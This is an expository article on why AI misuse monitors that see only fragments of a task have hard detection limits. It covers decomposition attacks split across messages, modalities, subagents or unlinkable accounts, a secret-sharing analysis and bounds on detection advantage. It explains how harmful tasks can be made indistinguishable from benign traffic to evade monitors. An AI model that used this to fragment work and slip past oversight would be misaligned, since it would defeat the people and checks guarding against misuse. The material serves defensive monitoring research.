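# Fundamental limits on monitors that see only parts of a decomposed task

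## What does it mean for a monitor to see only part of a task?

An AI monitor is a system, separate from the AI it watches, that reads some of that AI's inputs, outputs or actions and can raise an alarm or block them. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, train the models to refuse harmful requests. People keep finding ways around that training, so monitors serve as a second safeguard. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes "classifiers", separate AI systems that check requests to the company's Claude Fable 5 model for possible misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over the response and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests.

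A monitor that sees only part of a task can detect harm fairly easily when the harm is all in one place. Detection is harder when the task arrives in ordinary pieces that become harmful only when someone puts them together. Most language model services are poorly equipped to notice this because their defences judge only the current request (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*).

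### How a task comes to be in pieces

In the simplest case, a user splits a task across messages, asking for one component and then another, in the same conversation or in several. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors on harmful tasks made up of three to thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven.

A task can also be split by modality, the kind of data it uses, when one filter checks the text and another checks the image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studies cases where a safe text and a safe image together lead to an unsafe output, and uses a benchmark of such cases called SIUO. The practice of checking text and images separately may partly be left over from earlier systems. Today's image-editing systems focus far more on the text of a request than on the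 image, and *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) traces this to safety mechanisms that probably began in single-modality pipelines, where the threat was one bad text or one bad image.

A single job can also be split among AI agents, which are models that work in a loop and take actions with tools such as a browser or a code editor. One agent can plan the job and pass parts of it to others, called subagents. A monitor that watches one subagent sees only that subagent's part.

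A person or group may also use several accounts, so even a service that stores everything may be unable to tell which requests belong together. Requests are called linkable if the service can tell that they come from the same user or group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts behind one campaign, although that campaign was meant to copy the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models, not to hide a harmful task in fragments.

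A piece of a task can be a message, an image, a subagent's work, or an answer sent to one account. In each case, the monitor sees only some of the task's pieces.

### View, cadence and score

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function. If τ is the full record of messages, the view V(τ) is the subset of τ that the monitor can read when it decides, and the cadence C(τ) is the subset of the positions 1, …, |τ| at which it looks. The scoring function turns what the monitor has read into a number, which in their experiments is a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The monitor flags the task the first time the score reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent work.

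Their simplest monitor reads each agent message on its own and scores the action in it. Another reads the whole conversation so far at every message and scores the intent of the tasks taken together. How often a monitor runs matters because an alarm can come too late. Nobody can recall data that an agent has already sent out, for example. Timing also limits what a monitor can see. A monitor that has to decide at the third message of seven cannot read the other four, since they do not exist yet. Waiting until the end of the conversation lets a monitor read everything, but leaves it the least chance to prevent harm.

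Of the three components, only the view sets hard limits. An engineer can replace a poor scoring function, but no scoring function can use a piece of the task that is missing from the view.

A stateless monitor evaluates only the current piece of a task, while a stateful monitor also uses earlier ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stateful defence as one that reviews a buffer of past queries and responses from a user with a stable account or identifier. The defence blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

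A monitor has a joint view if it sees all the pieces of a task together, and a partial view if it sees only some of them in isolation. This is separate from whether it has state, meaning memory of earlier inputs. A monitor may store every message in an account and still miss the half of the task that went through another account. If the pieces arrive together, a monitor has a joint view even without memory. For example, *OmniGuard* (2025), a family of guard models that accept text, images, video and audio in any combination, can judge a picture and its caption in one pass.

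### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

Detection is a statistical test. Under one hypothesis the task is benign, under the other it is harmful, and each hypothesis gives every possible view some probability. The monitor reads the view that actually occurred and has to choose. Suppose a monitor gives scores of low, medium or high, and someone runs it on 100 benign and 100 harmful tasks with these (invented) results:

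| Score | Benign tasks | Harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 20 |
| Medium | 20 | 30 |
| High | 10 | 50 |

If the monitor flags only the high scores, its true-positive rate (the share of harmful cases it flags) is 0.5 and its false-positive rate (the share of benign cases it flags) is 0.1. The detection advantage is the difference between them, 0.4. A monitor that flags everything, or flags at random, has an advantage of 0. Flagging the medium scores too raises the true-positive rate to 0.8, the false-positive rate to 0.3 and the advantage to 0.5.

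AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful task above a random benign one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. In the table, a harmful task with a high score ranks above 90 of the 100 benign tasks and ties with 10, one with a medium score ranks above 70 and ties with 20, and one with a low score only ties with 70. The chances are therefore 0.95, 0.80 and 0.35, and weighting them by the share of harmful tasks at each score gives an AUROC of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.785.

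A monitor's performance can depend heavily on the scoring function alone. Pramod and colleagues tested two monitors that both saw the whole conversation so far. The test was on prompt injection, where an email or web page that the agent reads contains a harmful instruction. The monitor that scored the intent of the tasks had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while the one that scored the agent's current action reached 0.985.

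All of these figures describe a particular monitor. Total variation distance describes the view, and so the best that any monitor could do with it. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. For a finite list of possible views it equals half the sum of the absolute differences,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|.

If the three scores were the entire view, the total variation distance would be (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5. A flagging rule is a choice of event ("the view is one of these"), so no rule's detection advantage can exceed the total variation distance. The rule that flags exactly the views that are more likely under the harmful hypothesis achieves this maximum. In the example, this rule flags medium and high scores, for an advantage of 0.5. Randomising does not help, because a randomised rule only averages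 over fixed ones.

Mutual information measures the dependence as the number of bits one variable reveals about another. If benign and harmful tasks are equally common, the monitor starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind of task it has. A high score leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty, a medium score 0.97 and a low score 0.76. Weighted by how often each score occurs, the average is 0.78, so the score carries about 0.22 bits about whether the task is harmful. When the mutual information is zero, view and intent are independent, the total variation distance is also zero, and no monitor can do better than guessing. Secret sharing creates this independence deliberately by splitting a secret into shares so that small groups of shares reveal nothing about it.

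More computation on the same view raises neither number. Sun and colleagues rely on this fact, known as the data processing inequality. Nothing a service derives from the requests it has already seen, such as a classifier score, a summary or a fresh sample from the model, can add a connection between users that was missing from the requests and their metadata. Such derived information may still be worth computing, since a real monitor usually makes much less than the best possible use of its view.

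The results also depend on which benign tasks the attacks are compared with. Sun and colleagues use two populations: ordinary background requests and 11,393 "matched controls", which are benign requests for the same functionality that some step of an attack needs. The matched controls are much harder to tell from an attack. The accepted false-positive rate also varies between papers. Pramod and colleagues allow up to 10%, while Sun and colleagues allow at most 1% for the matched controls and 0.5% for the background requests. A 10% rate would be high in a real service, because misuse is rare there. If 10 tasks in 10,000 are harmful, the rule that flags only high scores in the table would catch 5 of them, along with 999 innocent ones.

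### Decomposition attacks

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into pieces that each look acceptable, then combines the results. In Pramod and colleagues' logical formulation, the sub-requests together are enough to accomplish the harmful goal, but none is enough alone. Sun and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The service must refuse a direct request for the harmful task, the attacker must be unable to finish the task without the service, and a stateless classifier should allow each piece on its own. Unlike an ordinary jailbreak, which tricks a model into producing forbidden output, a decomposition attack need not produce any single forbidden output, so an output filter may have nothing to catch.

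In his fiction, Isaac Asimov described a loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics that lets several robots together poison a person, because each performs a step that looks innocent to it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, credit Asimov in a footnote to their account of "mosaic prompts", with which a user collects permissible outputs from separate conversations and combines them into an impermissible one. The paper also argues, more broadly, that no filter can reliably judge what a text means. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "decomposition attack" in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* and automated the process by having one model write the sub-questions and piece together another model's answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refuses malicious work with a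 weak one that does not. On one coding task, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone got much above 3%.

In that last arrangement, the openly malicious piece goes to the weak model, which may run on the attacker's own computer. A monitor run by the capable model's provider therefore sees only harmless pieces.

To measure how acceptable the pieces look, Brown and colleagues assembled biology questions that safety-trained models consistently refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of these questions when asked directly, but 48% of the sub-questions that an attacking model wrote in their place. It still declined about half of the sub-questions, so the pieces carry some signal, but a much weaker one than the original questions.

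Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents an operation against roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions, that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The tasks looked legitimate in isolation. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, though by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting the same operating model among every class of attacker it had investigated.

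### What the monitor learns and what the user gains

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is how much the pieces reveal to the monitor about what the user intends. The second is how much the answers help the user do something harmful.

Total variation distance and mutual information, applied to the monitor's view, deal with intent. For the user's gain, Glukhov and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper a measure that they call impermissible information leakage. Take a question whose correct answer is dangerous to know, and let p be the attacker's confidence in that answer before the exchange and p′ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

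p′ · log(p′ / p).

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives less than 0.03 bits, which seems right because the attacker still does not know the answer. Unlike mutual information, the measure does not count information that makes the user confident of a harmless answer, which the provider has no reason to mind. The same paper derives bounds on the expected leakage, which a service can meet only by serving its honest users somewhat less well.

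A person's requests can reveal a lot about their intent while gaining them almost nothing, or the reverse. Someone who announces a violent purpose and is refused has revealed their intent but gained no help. A patient attacker who asks only what students ask may reveal no intent and still get every piece of the task. A student could also ask all the same questions out of curiosity, and a monitor that treats a complete set of pieces as proof of a plot will be wrong about that student.

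Sun and colleagues model this distinction by grouping the same requests in two ways. A linkable group contains the requests that the service can associate with one another. An access coalition is whoever receives a set of answers and can pool them. One coalition may work through many accounts that the service cannot link, and a single account may serve several people with separate purposes. They then describe two worlds in which the service records the same requests, in the same order, from the same three groups. In one world, the three groups pass their answers to a single party out of the service's sight, and in the other, the answers are never combined. A monitor that has only those records must act the same way in both worlds, even though someone holds the complete set of answers in only one of them.

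## Can every piece be innocent when the whole is harmful?

Yes, and exactly so, not just roughly. Suppose a task comes in two pieces, each a single bit. In a benign task the two bits are equal, and in a harmful task they are opposite. Apart from that they are random:

| Piece 1, piece 2 | Probability if benign | Probability if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1, 0 | 0 | ½ |
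| 1, 1 | ½ | 0 |

Each of the two pieces, taken alone, is a fair coin flip whether the task is benign or harmful, so a monitor that reads only one piece cannot tell which it is. A monitor that reads both classifies the task correctly every time.

If benign and harmful tasks are equally common, a monitor starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. The labels remain equally likely whether piece 1 is a 0 or a 1, so the mutual information between piece 1 and the label is 0 bits. Piece 2 also carries 0 bits about the label, but the two pieces together carry the full 1 bit. The total variation distance between the benign and harmful distributions is ½(|½ − ½| + |½ − ½|) = 0 for either piece and ½(½ + ½ + ½ + ½) = 1 for the pair. Both measures stay at 0 for a single piece however rare harm is. If one task in a thousand is harmful, the monitor starts with only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty,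 all of which remains after it reads one piece and none after it reads both.

The label here is the exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕) of the two bits, which is 1 when they differ. The same construction works for any number of pieces n. A benign task consists of n random bits with an even number of 1s, and a harmful task of n random bits with an odd number. Anyone who sees all but one of the bits sees independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the missing bit can make the total number of 1s even or odd.

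### Sharing a secret

Cryptographers have built on this idea since 1979, when Adi Shamir and G. R. Blakley each published a method for dividing a secret among several people. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks, one for every group of five, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

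Shamir's replacement is a (k, n) threshold scheme. A dealer turns the secret into n shares such that any k of them determine it, while any k − 1 leave every possible secret as likely as before. The method is based on the fact that it takes two points to determine a line.

Suppose k = 2, n = 3 and the secret is 5, with all arithmetic done modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7). The dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 6, say 3, and gets the line 5 + 3x. The shares are the heights of this line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14, or 1, 4 and 0 modulo 7.

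Someone who holds only the share for x = 1 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 1, modulo 7. That fits every secret:

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that would give this share | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each possible secret corresponds to exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any of the seven slopes, so the share is no evidence for one secret over another. The slopes must include 0, because otherwise the holder of this share could rule out a secret of 1.

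One more share reveals the secret. The line has height 1 at x = 1 and height 4 at x = 2, so it climbs by 3 per step. The secret is the height at x = 0, which is 1 − 3 = −2, or 5 modulo 7.

For larger k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random, modulo a prime larger than both the secret and n. Any k points determine the polynomial. Given only k − 1 points, exactly one polynomial passes through them for each possible secret, and all of these polynomials are equally likely, so the argument from the table still applies.

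In the monitoring problem, the secret is the label. The two-bit task splits it into two shares, a random bit and that bit XOR the label, and both are needed to recover it. Since only the label has to stay hidden, a piece can contain plenty of readable content about everything else.

A threshold counts all shares equally, but a scheme can give some people more shares than others. In one of Shamir's examples, a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and signing a cheque takes three shares. The president can sign alone, while an executive needs help. More generally, a scheme has an access structure, which is the list of groups that can recover the secret. Any group that contains a listed group is also on the list. *Secret Sharing and Shared Information* (Rauh, 2017) states the requirements in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits.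 A group on the list has no uncertainty about the secret. A scheme is perfect if every other group has as much uncertainty as someone with no shares.

Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in 1987 that for every access structure, or rule about which combinations of pieces reveal a label, there is a perfect scheme in which all other combinations reveal nothing about it. The usual drawback is size, since each share in a perfect scheme needs at least as much entropy as the secret. For a one-bit label, that can be as little as one bit per piece.

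Ramp schemes allow some leakage in return for smaller shares. *Strongly Secure Ramp Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Iwamoto and Yamamoto, 2018) describes the threshold version, in which k − L or fewer shares reveal nothing about the secret and each further share reveals another 1/L of it, until any k shares recover it all. With k = 4 and L = 2, two shares reveal nothing, three reveal half and four reveal everything.

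However, revealing half of a secret can mean different things. In one of their examples, the secret consists of two numbers modulo 17. Shares 3, 6 and 15 together reveal one of the two numbers. Shares 1, 2 and 3 reveal just as many bits, but only about how the two numbers are related, not about either number on its own. Pieces of real tasks tend to leak something, so they probably resemble ramp shares more than perfect ones.

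### Information that only the combination holds

Information theorists use the word synergy for information that sources provide jointly and that none of them provides alone. The two-bit task is the standard example. In 2010 Williams and Beer proposed a general way of accounting for it, called partial information decomposition. With two pieces X₁ and X₂ and a target T, such as the label, it splits the total into four amounts: redundant information R that both pieces have, unique information U₁ and U₂ that only one piece has, and synergy S. They have to satisfy

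I(X₁; T) = R + U₁,
I(X₂; T) = R + U₂,
I(X₁, X₂; T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

In the two-bit task the left-hand sides are 0, 0 and 1. If no amount can be negative, then R, U₁ and U₂ are all 0 and S is 1 bit. In most cases, the three equations and this assumption are not enough to determine the four unknowns, so at least one of them needs a separate definition. Researchers have proposed many definitions but have not agreed on one.

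Rauh studied the problem using secret sharing, where it is unusually clear who knows what. A single perfect scheme causes no difficulty, because all of its information falls into the category that matches its access structure. Rauh then required the accounting to also work when two independent secrets are shared among the same people, and this modest extension leads to a contradiction.

In the example, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coins, X₃ = X₁ ⊕ X₂, and the target is the whole triple. The triple holds only 2 bits, because any two of its members determine the third. The value of X₁ is available both from X₁ itself and from X₂ and X₃ together, so this 1 bit has its own category. By symmetry, X₂ and X₃ each have a separate category containing 1 bit. These three categories total 3 bits, but the triple holds only 2, so the category for what any two of the variables provide must contain −1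 bit or less.

Rauh finds a negative amount hard to interpret, because correct information never hurts on average, even though a single true fact can mislead someone by chance. The alternatives are to value combined schemes differently or to add categories. Rauh suspects that some categories are missing, because the three coins contain one bit of redundancy that is not in any one of them. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, use the same triple and count the synergy directly. Each coin can be predicted only from the other two together, so the three coins give 3 bits of synergy in a system with only 2 bits. They fix the accounting for three variables, then prove that no fix of that kind works in general for four or more.

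*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no definition of the split can keep three properties of ordinary information at once. The first is that amounts are never negative. The second is that information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other part once the first is known. The third is that relabelling, including listing the parts in a different order, changes nothing.

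Their proof uses only two fair coins and asks how much information they share about a target made up of coin 1 and the XOR of the two coins. Counting information about coin 1 first, and then about the XOR, gives a total of 0 bits, because coin 2 has no information about coin 1, and coin 1 adds nothing about the XOR once it is already known. The total is 1 bit if the XOR is counted first. Neither coin alone has any information about the XOR, but once the XOR is known, each coin determines the value of coin 1. The amount of shared information therefore depends on the order in which the parts of the target are counted. Any two of the properties can hold together, so a researcher has to choose which one to give up.

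None of this affects the limit on monitors, because the mutual information between a view and the label is well defined however one divides it up, and so is the total variation distance. Problems arise when someone tries to measure how much of a monitor's evidence lies "in the combination", or builds a detector around a synergy score.

FlowGuard, a detector presented in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026), uses such a score to flag harmful combinations of a harmless text and a harmless image. It compares a model's internal predictions from the text, from the image and from both, and treats negative synergy as a warning sign, meaning that the model becomes less certain when it has both. Synergy is positive in the two-bit task, but there the 1 bit is information about harm, whereas FlowGuard's score concerns the model's own predictions. Negative synergy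 may therefore be a useful symptom, but it does not measure how much the combination reveals about intent.

Even a system that sees both pieces may fail to use the information they contain together. In *SynIB* (2026), models trained on two-part inputs easily learned examples that could be answered from a single part. The XOR examples, whose answers depend on both parts, were scarce in training. An ordinary model memorised these examples instead of learning the rule, so its training accuracy on them rose while its accuracy on new ones stayed at chance.

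### The same result without probability

A related result doesn't involve chance. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an AI system as a set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database, plus rules for what they make possible together. A rule applies only when all of its inputs are present. In the paper's travel-booking example, the system can book a flight once it has both an optimised price and a visa check. The closure of a set of capabilities is the set that results from applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities.

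Spera proves that the union of two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe, using three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Only f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe because it can reach nothing further, but the two agents together can reach f. The result depends on the rule requiring both inputs, because if every rule had a single input, at least one of the agents could reach alone anything they could reach together.

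Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and says the underlying fact is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians know it from systems of if-then rules, and computer scientists know it from models of concurrent processes. Security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions can combine into a dangerous one. Spera claims to add a precise version for AI agents and their tools, which implies that a developer who certifies each component separately and then connects them has no formal guarantee about the whole, however carefully each one was checked.

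This does not mean that most combinations are dangerous or that checking them is hopeless. With a complete list of rules, one can compute the closure of the combined set in time proportional to the length of the list. The paper also states that it is computationally hard to decide whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set, meaning that removing any member would make it safe. That cannot be right as stated, unless many problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are easy, because one can run the paper's own fast algorithm on the set and then again with each member removed in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take very long, since there may be exponentially many. In practice, the first obstacle is getting a complete list of rules. A travel company can write down what its booking tools do together, but nobody has a complete list of what people can do with the answers of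 a general-purpose assistant.

Spera found conjunctive dependencies in 383 of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks (42.6%) from two public benchmarks. For one of the benchmarks, an automated rule identified the dependencies and human annotators checked a sample. These were ordinary tasks, so innocent work often has this structure, and a monitor cannot treat the structure itself as a warning.

The theorem is about whether a component is dangerous, while the two-bit task is about whether it is evidence of harm. An agent with only u₁ cannot do the forbidden thing, but a monitor that finds u₁ may still have learned something. Suppose u₁ and u₂ each appear independently in half of all tasks, and a task is harmful when it contains both. A quarter of tasks are then harmful, so a monitor starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a task is harmful. If u₁ is absent, the task is certainly benign.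 If u₁ is present, the task is equally likely to be harmful or benign. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so u₁ alone carries 0.31 bits of information. Changing the rates cannot make both components uninformative. Every harmful task contains both u₁ and u₂, so for neither to be informative, every benign task would also have to contain both, which would make it harmful.

### When does the analogy bind a monitor?

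Ordinary requests do not look like random numbers, as shares in Shamir's scheme do, but the analogy still holds because a monitor can miss the harm without that random appearance. Suppose a company runs a north clinic and a south clinic and uses an AI agent for office work. One request is for a clinic's visit records, listed by patient number without names. Another is for the list that matches a clinic's patient numbers to names. Together, the records and the list expose who was treated for what if they come from the same clinic, but they expose nobody if they come from different clinics.

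Suppose that in harmful tasks both requests concern the same clinic, north or south with equal probability, and that in benign tasks they concern different clinics, with the two orders equally likely. A monitor that reads one request sees "north" or "south" with equal probability, whether the task is harmful or benign. This is the two-bit task with the bits relabelled as ordinary office requests. It is also a case of Spera's conjunctive rules, with two dangerous pairs instead of one. The second pair allows the leakage to vanish, because every request that occurs in a harmful task now occurs equally often in a benign one.

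A piece of a task can be probably innocent and still help a monitor detect harm. It gives the monitor no information only if seeing it leaves the odds of harm unchanged. Suppose a request appears in every harmful task of some kind and in one benign task in 10,000. If one task in a million is harmful, then among a million tasks about 101 contain the request, and 100 of those are benign. Any one such request is therefore probably innocent, but seeing it raises the odds of harm ten-thousandfold, and a monitor that flags it has a detection advantage of 0.9999.

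Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, separate the two ideas formally, for attacks that split a harmful program among several AI agents. An attack is *locally benign* if every fragment, as the monitor sees it, counts as harmless while the assembled object is harmful. This makes it a genuine case of harm by combination, but does not by itself defeat a monitor, because harmless fragments can still differ statistically from normal traffic. They may be unusually long, for instance. The further condition is *ε-local indistinguishability*. Let P_ben,i be the distribution of what the monitor sees at position i in benign traffic, and P_att,i the distribution in attacks. The condition is that, at every position,

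TV(P_ben,i, P_att,i) ≤ ε.

If the total variation distance between a piece's distributions in benign and harmful tasks is at most ε, no monitor that reads only that piece can have a detection advantage above ε. The bound requires no other assumption. In the two-bit task, ε = 0, so the advantage is exactly zero. Secret sharing therefore describes a monitor's position only if everything the monitor can see of a piece is equally likely in benign and harmful tasks.

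"Everything the monitor can see" includes more than the text of the requests. If requests for the north clinic's records come at noon in benign tasks and at midnight in harmful ones, a monitor with access to the time can tell them apart, though one with access only to the text may not be able to. The condition also depends on which benign tasks are used for comparison. The subject of a request may reveal an attack among general background traffic, but would hardly do so among Sun and colleagues' matched controls.

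Hu and Wang's bound applies to a single check of a single fragment. A service that flags a task whenever any of its fragments sets off the monitor combines several checks, which already gives it a crude joint view. In the two-bit task, flagging every 1 catches all the harmful tasks, since each contains a 1, along with half of the benign ones. The combined advantage is 0.5, although each monitor has none on its own. Most of this advantage disappears at useful false-positive rates. If fragments match benign traffic exactly and the monitor flags at most 1% of them at each position, a service that watches three fragments per task will catch at most 3% of harmful tasks.

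In secret sharing, the dealer guarantees the condition by drawing random numbers, but nobody does this for the requests that reach an AI service. How often the pieces of a harmful task also appear in innocent requests depends on what other people are working on. The same piece can therefore be uninformative in one service and suspicious in another. Code that uploads a file to a server is a routine request for a coding assistant, but it would stand out in an app that suggests recipes.

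## How much can a monitor learn from pieces that leak a little?

The pieces of a real harmful task seldom match innocent traffic exactly. Some are oddly worded or unusually long, and some concern things that few other people ask about. The total variation distance ε between a piece's benign and harmful distributions measures this leak. A short proof shows that ε caps the detection advantage of every monitor that reads the piece alone.

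A monitor's rule gives each possible view v a probability φ(v) of raising the alarm. Averaging φ over the harmful distribution gives the true-positive rate (TPR), and averaging it over the benign one gives the false-positive rate (FPR), so

TPR − FPR = Σ φ(v) · (P_att(v) − P_ben(v)).

The best rule sets φ(v) = 1 where the difference in brackets is positive and φ(v) = 0 where it is negative, because flagging there would only lower the sum. No rule's advantage can therefore exceed the sum of the positive differences. Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones add up to half of Σ |P_att(v) − P_ben(v)|, which is ε.

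Hu and Wang give essentially this proof for monitors of multi-agent systems. The proof holds however the rule computes φ(v), so the limit is the same for a list of forbidden words and for a language model with unlimited computing time. The same limit applies to detectors of AI-written text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that the overlap between human and machine writing "belongs to the statistical experiment, not to the ingenuity of the classifier". If human and machine texts are equally common, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + ε)/2. For ε = 0.05 that is 52.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

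### Processing the same piece again

By the data processing inequality, mentioned earlier, a monitor cannot get more out of a piece by rescoring it, summarising it or turning it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If T is any such step, then

TV(T(P), T(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

This follows from the bound above. Anyone who has the piece can apply T and then use any rule for the summary, so every such rule is also a rule for the piece and has an advantage of at most ε. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, states the inequality for random steps as well as fixed ones. The inequality therefore covers a monitor that asks a language model for several verdicts and averages them, as Pramod and colleagues do. Averaging makes a noisy score steadier and can bring the monitor's advantage closer to ε, but cannot raise it above ε.

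The inequality applies only while the view stays the same. General knowledge that a model acquired in training is part of the rule φ, so the inequality still applies. But a monitor that looks up the account's earlier messages has a larger view, which has its own ε.

Processing can also throw evidence away. In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) drew 10,000 points from each of two populations that were identical except that 1% of the second came from a separate cluster, which made the true total variation distance just under 0.01. They trained a classifier to score how likely each point was to come from the second population. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, it flagged 48.5% of the second population and 48.8% of the first, so the flags did not distinguish the two. At a cutoff of 0.7, the same classifier flagged 75 points from the second population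 and 13 from the first. The evidence was in a few unusual points, which the usual cutoff grouped with thousands of ordinary ones.

### What a small leak allows

With ε = 0.05, a monitor that flags 1% of benign pieces can catch at most 6% of harmful ones. If it flags 10% of benign pieces, the limit rises to 15%. If one piece in 100 is harmful, at most about one in 18 alarms is correct when the monitor flags 1% of benign pieces.

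The bound also limits AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate u. At every threshold the curve lies at or below u + ε, and it can never rise above 1. The area that stays out of reach is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − ε, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)²/2 = ½ + ε − ε²/2.

For ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.549. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) derives the same formula for detectors of AI-generated images.

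A monitor cannot always reach these limits, because one leak can be much more useful than another of the same size. Suppose 5% of harmful pieces contain a phrase that never occurs in benign ones. Flagging the phrase catches 5% of harmful pieces with no false positives, and flagging 1% of the rest at random brings the total to 5.95%, almost the limit. Suppose instead that harmful pieces arrive in the afternoon 52.5% of the time and benign ones 47.5% of the time. The distance is again 0.05, but to stay at 1% false positives, the monitor can flag only about one afternoon piece in 48, which catches 1.1% of harmful pieces. The best possible AUROC is 0.525 in both cases, so AUROC alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of leak.

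### Weak leaks add up

A monitor has more chances to detect a harmful task when the task has many pieces. For example, a monitor might flag 1% of benign pieces and 6% of harmful ones, in tasks made of 20 independent pieces. If the service stops a task as soon as the monitor flags any piece, it stops 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of benign tasks and 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%, of harmful ones. The detection advantage grows from 0.05 for one piece to 0.53 for the whole task.

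Few services could stop 18% of their innocent work, but they can wait for more flags before acting:

| Flags needed to stop a task of 20 pieces | Benign tasks stopped | Harmful tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 71% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 11% |

A service that waits for two flags before stopping a task catches a third of harmful tasks. At the same false-positive rate, a monitor that judges a single piece could catch at most 6.7%. With 100 pieces, a service that waits for five flags stops 72% of harmful tasks and 0.3% of benign ones.

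For K independent pieces with the same ε, the total variation distance between whole benign and harmful tasks is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^K. This is because a benign piece and a harmful piece can be drawn together so that they match with probability 1 − ε, without changing the distribution of either. If each pair is drawn this way independently, all K pairs match with probability (1 − ε)^K, and the two tasks then look the same. With ε = 0.05 and 20 pieces, the limit is 0.64. When Kε is small, the limit is close to Kε.

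Kontorovich proves a limit in the other direction. The distance between whole tasks is at least about 0.18 times ε√K, as long as ε√K is no more than 1. The gap between growth like √K and growth like K is real, and no formula that uses only the ε of each piece can close it. Kontorovich's proof relies on the same contrast as the phrase and the afternoon messages, which give the following figures when all pieces are independent:

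| | Phrase found only in harmful pieces | Slight excess of afternoon pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Best advantage with 1 piece | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Best advantage with 20 pieces | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Best advantage with 400 pieces | almost 1 | 0.68 |

Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers both cases. If a feature occurs in a share p of benign pieces and a share q of harmful ones, the distance over n pieces is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of

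1, n|p − q| and √n · |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)).

The last denominator is small when the feature is rare in both kinds of piece, so a given difference in frequency provides more evidence there. A service would do better to look for rare features than for slight shifts in common ones.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, against more pessimistic views, that AI text can be detected reliably given enough samples. A distance of 0.1 limits AUROC to about 0.6 for one text, but a detector can combine evidence from the many posts on a social media account. They estimate that the number of texts required is on the order of 1/ε². That many is always enough, up to a constant factor, but a monitor can detect some leaks with far fewer. It can detect the phrase in the table with only about 1/ε pieces, or 20 instead of 400.

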